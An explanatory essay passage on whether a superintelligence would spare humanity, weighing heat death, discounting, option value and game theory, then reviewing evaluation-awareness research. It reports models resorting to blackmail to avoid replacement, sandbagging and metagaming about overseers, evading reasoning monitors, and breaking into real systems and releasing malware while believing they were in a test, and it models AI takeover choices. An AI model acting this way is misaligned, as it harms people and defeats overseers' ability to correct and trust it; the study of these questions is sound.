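If a civilisation's matter is at 300 K and the background is at 3 K, this comes to about 94. If the civilisation waits until the background has cooled to 0.3 K, the figure is about 992, more than ten times as many. A civilisation that couldn't wait would get the 94 and then almost nothing more, because its matter would have cooled to the background temperature and would afterwards be only slightly warmer than the background.

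Bennett and colleagues admit that their model is crude and that it is unclear whether even this late reason for waiting would survive a more realistic one. But their main objection seems right, and it weakens the hope that a patient AI would leave things alone. They show that a cooling universe gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize matter, even matter it can't use as fuel. It could build insulated containers from that matter, trap some of today's radiation inside, and later exploit the temperature difference between the containers. They add that the same reasoning applies to any project that needs thermodynamic work, which would include making paperclips as well as computing.

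Sandberg and colleagues also expect a civilisation to expand before it sleeps. The two sides therefore disagree about when an AI would use its resources, but agree that it would gather them early. The multiplier of 10³⁰ also does not change the fraction of its resources an AI gives up by sparing humanity, because it raises the value of the Earth and every other planet by the same factor.

### Whether an ending makes everything pointless

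The simplest hope is that a superintelligence would see that nothing lasts and lose interest in conquest. Reconstructed, the argument's premises are that heat death will eventually undo everything the AI achieves and that an achievement that will be undone isn't worth harming anyone for.

The second premise is a value judgement that an AI need not share. A paperclip maximiser could value the number of paperclips that ever exist, or the total years they exist. A paperclip that lasts a trillion years and then decays adds to the total on either measure. People also pursue goals whose results they know won't last forever, such as raising children who will one day die.

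A finite supply of energy gives the AI a reason to conserve it. If energy were unlimited, the AI could leave some for humans without limiting what it could do in the long run. With a fixed supply, any energy humans use is unavailable for the AI's own goal. This is true even if the goal values an activity for its own sake, because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, acting also takes resources.

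An AI that cared only about permanent results would have no reason to kill humans or to spare them if it were certain that nothing could be permanent. Their fate might then depend on whatever it was already doing. If it thought there was even a small chance of permanence, it would base its whole plan on that chance, since its choices wouldn't matter to it otherwise. It might well gather as much matter as possible and search for a way to escape heat death.

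### Whether an AI could afford to be patient

An AI with trillions of years ahead of it might seem to have no need to hurry. It could let humanity live out its history on Earth and use the planet afterwards. Sandberg and colleagues don't apply their hypothesis to humans in this way, but they give reasons to expect patience. An advanced civilisation would face few dangers that might stop it from getting a later reward, and it could pause its thinking so that a long wait seemed to pass in an instant.

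A patient AI would value future resources nearly as much as present ones, so it would not want to lose distant galaxies permanently. Each year it delayed its expansion would reduce the amount of the universe it could reach by about one part in 5 billion. Even an AI that planned to stay dormant for a trillion years would want to launch its probes first.

Patience could help humans more once the probes had left. Stars radiate so little of their mass that an AI able to convert matter directly into energy could let the Sun shine on Earth for another five billion years and still have almost all of the Sun's mass left. It would have to keep watch in the meantime. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a sleeping civilisation would control younger ones within its territory, which might mean limiting their technology or preventing them from arising.

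All this means an AI would give up less by sparing humanity, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to do so. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, tries to supply a reason by borrowing from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler restrains himself because he owns a share of his subjects' future output. If he takes everything this year, they will produce less next year.

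In Thompson's model, a superintelligence with no rivals can take everything that humans have now, worth S, and only a little in each later period, worth s. Alternatively, it can tax them and receive a moderate amount, T, in every period. Its discount factor, δ, is how much it values one unit of resources next period compared with one unit now. It does better by taxing if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose an AI can either rob humans for a one-time gain of 10 (S) and then earn 1 in each later period (s), or tax them for 4 in every period (T). It prefers to tax them if its discount factor δ, the weight it gives each period relative to the one before, is at least two thirds. At a δ of 0.9, taxing them forever is worth 40 and robbing them is worth 19. At 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and robbing is worth 11. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, which means having a high δ, because a digital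 mind with backups has no natural lifespan.

Some versions of Thompson's argument rest on time horizons. When humans can still punish theft, the threat deters the AI even in a single round. When they can escape to a rival AI, or refuse to produce anything unless the AI pays in advance, its restraint depends on how much it values later periods. He concludes that humans fare worst only if the AI is short-sighted and they can neither punish nor escape it.

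The model assumes that humans keep making something the AI wants. Thompson defends this by comparative advantage, arguing that even an AI better at everything might leave simple work to humans and spend its own time on interstellar engineering. Yudkowsky's earlier reply also applies, since an AI that got rid of humans could use their land and sunlight itself.

Suppose the AI could replace humans and earn 5 from their land in each later period, instead of the 1 it could steal from impoverished humans. At a δ of 0.9, taking everything is worth 55, compared with 40 for taxing them. At 0.99, it is worth 505, compared with 400. If the AI can earn more from the land than it gets in tax, no amount of patience will protect humans, and the more patient the AI is, the more it gains by replacing them.

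### Keeping humans in case they prove useful

Turchin's point that killing humanity can't be undone rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Other writers have made the same argument in open letters to future AIs, hoping the letters will end up in training data. Chakrabarti (2025) revised a 2023 letter by James Miller and others, addressing it to an AI that neither loves nor hates humans. He calls the attempt probably quixotic.

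Chakrabarti argues that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn a great deal. It might discover a reason to value humans, such as a universal morality, or find that a different way of thinking complements its own. It might also want to study an evolved species before meeting others in space. Recreating humanity and its ecosystem could require more resources than preserving them, and the recreated people would have less reason to trust it. If the AI still plans to go ahead, Chakrabarti asks that it at least make sure first that it can restore the Earth.

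A rebuttal to the 2023 letter, written as advice to a future AI, objects that nobody has done the calculations for this comparison. It also claims that an AI could keep its options open by keeping a few thousand people in a space habitat, just as conserving sloths doesn't require a billion of them. An AI that ran the habitat could cut off their air if they caused trouble.

A rough calculation supports the rebuttal. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will later want living humans. Preserving them now would save it from recreating them if that happened, so preservation is worthwhile only if recreating them would take more than a thousand times the resources. If keeping the Earth habitable delays its expansion by a month, the AI loses about a third of a galaxy. Recreating humans would then have to take the resources of more than 300 galaxies, which seems absurd for one planet's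 inhabitants, especially if the AI had stored their genomes and brain scans.

The energy case for leaving humans on Earth is stronger if the AI has already expanded and only has to give up the sunlight that reaches Earth. Preserving humans would then use less energy than recreating them if recreation took more than about half a billionth of the Sun's output over the same period. Rebuilding a biosphere might well take that much if the period were short. Even then, the AI could instead keep humans in a habitat that needs less sunlight than Earth.

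A superintelligence could not recreate some things, such as the ideas humanity would have had if it had survived. Chakrabarti suggests that a few people in many billions produce insights unlike anything before them. This is the best reason to preserve a whole civilisation rather than a sample, but it depends on humans thinking of something useful that a superintelligence could neither think of itself nor discover by simulating people.

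### Looking outside the universe for more energy

An AI that wanted to outlast heat death might need help from outside its universe. The argument, as reconstructed here, is that only simulators or other beings with their own energy could keep it running forever, so it should act in ways that might please them. Heat death would then be another reason to take seriously the kind of offers already discussed.

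The AI would probably look first for its own way to escape heat death. *The Beginning and the End* discusses several proposals. In the omega-point theory, a universe that collapses in the right way allows an unlimited number of computing steps in the finite time before it ends. Another proposal is to simulate a new universe on a collection of matter drifting through ever emptier space. Krauss and Starkman criticised this idea but granted that it was possible in theory. Research on any of these proposals would give the AI another use for matter and energy, and so another reason to expand.

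If a superintelligence did turn to outsiders for help, heat death would make their help more valuable, but it would not be evidence that they existed or wanted humans spared. Heat death would also make help from simulators who wanted humans dead more valuable, so the AI would still have to weigh the two kinds against each other. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't value outside help any more because of heat death, since a galaxy outside its universe would be worth as many paperclips as an equally useful one inside. The argument mainly concerns an AI that wants to run for ever, and such an AI would face the same problem of infinite rewards on both sides that undermines *The Simulation Gambit*.

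### A common enemy and a known last round

Humans and AIs would both suffer from heat death, so perhaps they would work together against it. This argument is also a reconstruction. Chakrabarti comes close by mentioning theories that life is "fundamentally a battle against entropy", but then discusses how strongly humans cling to existence and does not propose an alliance.

Two parties can face the same problem and still have conflicting interests. People in a lifeboat with too little water are all in danger, but whatever one of them drinks is lost to the others. Humans would be useful to a superintelligence facing heat death only if they contributed more to the search for a solution than they used up in resources, and it might not need their help.

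Selfish parties can come to cooperate if they deal with each other repeatedly, because each can reward or punish the other later. But this cooperation can break down if they know which round is the last. Suppose two AIs play the earlier prisoner's dilemma for exactly three rounds, and both know it. In each round, they get 3 planets each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

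In the third round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so each defects. In the second, each knows that the other will defect next time whatever happens now, so it gains nothing by cooperating and defects again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction because it works from the last round to the first, leads each to defect in the first round too. Each ends up with 3 planets instead of the 9 it would have had if both had always cooperated.

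The result depends on strong assumptions. If the players don't know which round will be the last, they can always hope for another. Suppose the chance of another round is the same after every round, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Continuing to cooperate is then worthwhile if that chance is at least one half.

Uncertainty about the other player can also encourage cooperation. Suppose a player in a two-round game thinks its opponent either cooperates until someone defects or always defects. Against the first kind, cooperating and then defecting earns 8 planets, while defecting twice earns 6. Against the second kind, the same choices earn 1 and 2. The player should therefore cooperate in the first round if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its opponent is the first kind. Logical reasoners who know they are playing against exact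 copies of themselves can cooperate even in the last round.

Thompson's repeated games have no final round, and heat death could in theory undermine their results by imposing one. If humans expected the AI to take everything in the last period, they would produce little for it then. The AI would therefore have little future output to protect in the period before, so it would take everything then too, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier period back to the present. But this assumes that people produce less because they expect to be robbed. If output fell only because theft had ruined their farms and factories, the AI would do better by taxing people until the last period and robbing them only then.

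In practice, heat death is too distant and its date too uncertain for backward induction to matter much. A more important last round comes when the AI no longer needs anything from humans, which could happen within years of a takeover. From then on, humans would have no way to reward or punish it.

### Whether humans would waste too much energy

An AI that wanted civilisation to last as long as possible might still be dangerous. SC2_Alexandros (2025) argues in a forum post that such an AI would regard the Sun as a limited store of hydrogen and try to make it last. Removing half a star's mass would make it about 11 times dimmer and let it burn almost six times as long. The AI could keep the removed hydrogen for later, but the Earth would freeze.

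The post also claims that a warm human body uses a million to 100 million times as much energy per logical operation as a cold reversible computer. An AI told to maximise the number of years lived by humans or their descendants might therefore move everyone into artificial habitats, reduce the population, or replace people with more efficient successors. It would have reason to act early, while it could still impose these changes.

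This is a weak source. The forum's moderators marked the post as falling short of their standard for new users, and it wrongly states that the background radiation is slowly warming. The post also gives its formula for the star's brightness as one for stars at least twice as heavy as the Sun.

The post also exaggerates the total waste. It estimates that eight billion people use about 10¹³ watts, which is one part in 40 trillion of the Sun's output. At that rate, they would take five billion years to use about as much energy as the Sun gives off in an hour. Letting the Sun shine normally would waste far more, but it would use up less than a thousandth of the Sun's mass, a small loss for an AI that could convert matter directly into energy. Only an AI that had to rely on fusion would have a strong reason to dim the Sun.

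The heat-death argument works better as a warning about the AI's goals. If the AI counts a digital successor running at low temperature as a continuation of humanity, replacing one person could free enough energy for at least a million such successors, assuming each needs no more computation than a human brain. The AI would then have a reason to replace everyone, even if people used only a tiny fraction of the available energy. If its goal also required that people now alive go on living as they choose, it could save far more energy elsewhere without harming them.

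## How present AI systems act when they suspect a test

Nobody can yet observe how a superintelligence would treat people in a world it suspects is simulated, so the closest evidence comes from present AI models that suspect they are being tested. Researchers call this suspicion evaluation awareness. If it reliably made models behave better, that would give some support to the hope that an AI unsure whether its world is real would spare humanity.

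Most of the evidence concerns large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Many of them write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can see when a model mentions that it may be in a test.

### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Needham's team tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score for this, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI used software tools to carry out a task.

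Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. A poor choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08. Asking models directly probably overstates what they notice by themselves.

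Models can also mistake real use for a test. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues showed six models transcripts of real coding sessions, and about half of the models' answers classified the transcripts as tests. The questions may have encouraged suspicion, but the result suggests that a model can doubt that it is in the real world even when it is, which the arguments about simulators require.

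A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity in six models differed enough between test prompts and real ones for a simple classifier to separate them with a score above 0.7. This shows that the models contain this information, but not that they use it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

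Making tests more realistic may not remove the suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to models. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. An AI that found itself able to take over the world could reason in the same way.

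### What models do when they think a scenario is real

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the model's only way to prevent the replacement.

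In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use, and asked it to consider which before acting. Anthropic ran this 500 times and published percentages, which correspond to the following counts.

| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 107 | 59 | 55.1% |
| The scenario was a test | 324 | 21 | 6.5% |
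| Neither | 69 | Not given | Not given |

The model was more than eight times as likely to blackmail the executive when it wrote that the situation was real as when it wrote that it was a test. This is consistent with suspicion restraining an AI, but the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached. Whatever inclined it to blackmail in a particular run might also have inclined it to call the scenario real. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

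When Claude Opus 4 was not instructed to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed the executive in 86 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the version of the scenario. With the instruction, the rate was well below that even in runs where the model said the situation was real. Raising the possibility of a test may therefore have restrained the model somewhat even when it decided that there wasn't one.

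Experiments that directly change a model's suspicion are better evidence of cause and effect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing evaluation awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour less common. Li and colleagues cite several other studies in which altering the relevant internal activity changed how safely models behaved. Suspecting a test seems to improve some models' behaviour, at least in some settings.

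All of the blackmail took place in fictional settings, and Anthropic knew of no cases in real use when it published the study. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up adds four kinds of misconduct, including secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud, but these also come from simulations. The experiments can show that behaviour varies with what a model writes about its situation, but they can't establish how often the same model would misbehave in a real company.

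### A rise in suspicion during training

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 model had become more likely to suspect a test during part of its training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the increase in more detail. This part of the training rewarded o3 for solving difficult tasks and came before any safety training. On tests of whether o3 would behave as its developers intended, the share of runs in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although it wasn't trained on those tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

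Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model's actions. It became more common on both kinds of test. In one experiment, they told the model that a high score would prevent its release, and its mentions of evaluation increased during training. They did not increase when the researchers said that a low score would prevent release. The model seemed to reason more about its overseers when it could gain from misleading them.

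Models did not behave better when they thought more about their overseers. In many of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour stayed similarly high or rose while metagaming became common. A model may also realise that it is in a test but misjudge what the testers want. For example, it may conclude that they will reward it for following every instruction, when they want it to refuse a dangerous one. According to a note in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an outside evaluator found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes changed its approach to suit the kind of test it thought it was in.

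Later training had mixed effects. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs and misconduct from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model acquired better motives or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a test of whether o3 would underperform on purpose, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misconduct from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

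Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. The two researchers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it. These cards show that evaluation awareness has made some safety results hard to interpret. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The company explained that the model had clearly recognised the tests, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

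Counting how often a model mentions a test has also become less informative. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did better on this measure than its predecessor. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Apollo Research tested early versions and found no egregious misbehaviour. But according to the part of the system card that Ivanov quotes, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment.

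Later models show no steady trend in how often they mention being tested. Claude Opus 4.8 did so more often than Anthropic's other recent models, although Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, notes that one automated measure showed the opposite. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found explicit mentions of being tested in 16 per cent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have been less likely to write its suspicions down.

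Google's Gemini 4 Argon showed much more evaluation awareness than earlier Gemini models. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz finds evidence both for and against the idea that this awareness affected the results. He quotes the model rejecting one deceptive act because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". This is close to the restraint that proponents of simulation arguments hope for, since the model's stated concern was how observers would judge the act rather than whom it would harm.

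OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to the card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If models like this become more likely to suspect a test and harder to monitor, good test results will be weaker evidence of how they would behave in real use.

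### When models mistook real targets for an exercise

Suspecting a simulation can also make an AI more willing to do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

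In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner. The models at first assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise, but they reacted differently when signs appeared that the systems were real.

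| Model | What it concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Eventually recognised that the system was real; in two runs, decided that the real company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems |
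| An internal research model | At first assumed that the targets were simulated, later decided that they were real | Broke into one company's application, then stopped |

Mythos 5 gives the clearest evidence that belief in a simulation made a model less restrained. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then misread some details of its surroundings as signs that everything was staged, and published the software. When real computers began installing it, the model took them for scripted parts of the test and did not reconsider.

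This explanation fits Opus 4.7 less well, because it continued after recognising that its target was real. The task was to attack something, so following instructions may have mattered as much as any belief about simulations. Anthropic also cautions that these were three isolated incidents rather than a controlled comparison. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

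Even so, the incidents resemble the case of simulators who reward aggression instead of restraint. The models understood that their testers wanted a successful attack but were wrong about where it would take place. An AI that thought its simulators were testing its ability to conquer a planet could make the same mistake, with much worse consequences.

The incidents also made Anthropic less certain about its models. In May 2026, it had rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited increased uncertainty after the disclosures. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the later card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful material in public software registries.

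### The proposal to teach AIs that they are in a simulation

In a 2026 preprint, Habdank proposes Simulation Theology, which would use the same kind of belief to make AIs safer by teaching them that a simulator will shut the world down if they harm humanity. The preprint sets out the worldview and a plan for testing whether a model that adopted it would deceive people less, but it reports no experiment.

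Habdank adds several doctrines to close loopholes. Under these doctrines, the simulator sees everything and can intervene without ending the simulation. Only human minds can move on to the world outside, so an AI gains nothing by taking humanity's place. Enslaving people or making their lives uniform would spoil the simulation, because the simulator needs free and varied lives to train on.

The plan has four stages:

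1. Give an existing model extra training on scenarios in which humanity's role in the simulation is a reason not to deceive, then measure its honesty.
2. Examine the model's internal workings for these ideas, and check whether they survive attempts to undermine them.
3. Add them to the written principles that developers use in training.
4. Include them from the beginning of a model's training.

The first stage would need a comparison with a model trained on the same scenarios but given ordinary reasons for honesty. Otherwise, any improvement might come from practising honesty rather than the theology. Habdank also proposes looking for references to the simulator in the model's reasoning, but a model could learn to write these because training rewarded them. He acknowledges that an AI might only pretend to believe and a superintelligence might reject the story.

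The July incidents suggest that hearing the theology might also make an AI care less about harming people, if it accepted that its world was simulated but not that people were the reason for the simulation. A fair test would check for this as well as for greater honesty.

### How far the comparison extends

When present models suspect a test, they usually have in mind one run by their developers, about whom they know a great deal. Developers publish rules for their models' behaviour and train them to follow them. An AI wondering about simulators would have no such guidance about what the simulators wanted. Models sometimes misjudge what even their own developers want, so an AI could easily misjudge simulators outside its universe.

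A model that behaves well in a suspected test may not be calculating rewards, either. Training could teach it to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, because doing so has earned rewards before. Such a habit might not extend to an AI that had already taken over and was deciding whether to give up 20 galaxies, which is far more than Claude Opus 4 had at stake when it refrained from blackmail in a scenario it called fictional.

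An AI's good behaviour when it suspects a test also does not show what it would do once it was sure that its world was real. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates suggest that an AI might then behave worse, while Anthropic's internal research model behaved better once it realised that its target was real. Matolcsi's proposal is meant to avoid this problem by rewarding only AIs that make themselves unable to harm humans before they find out whether they are in a simulation, but none of these experiments gave a model that choice.
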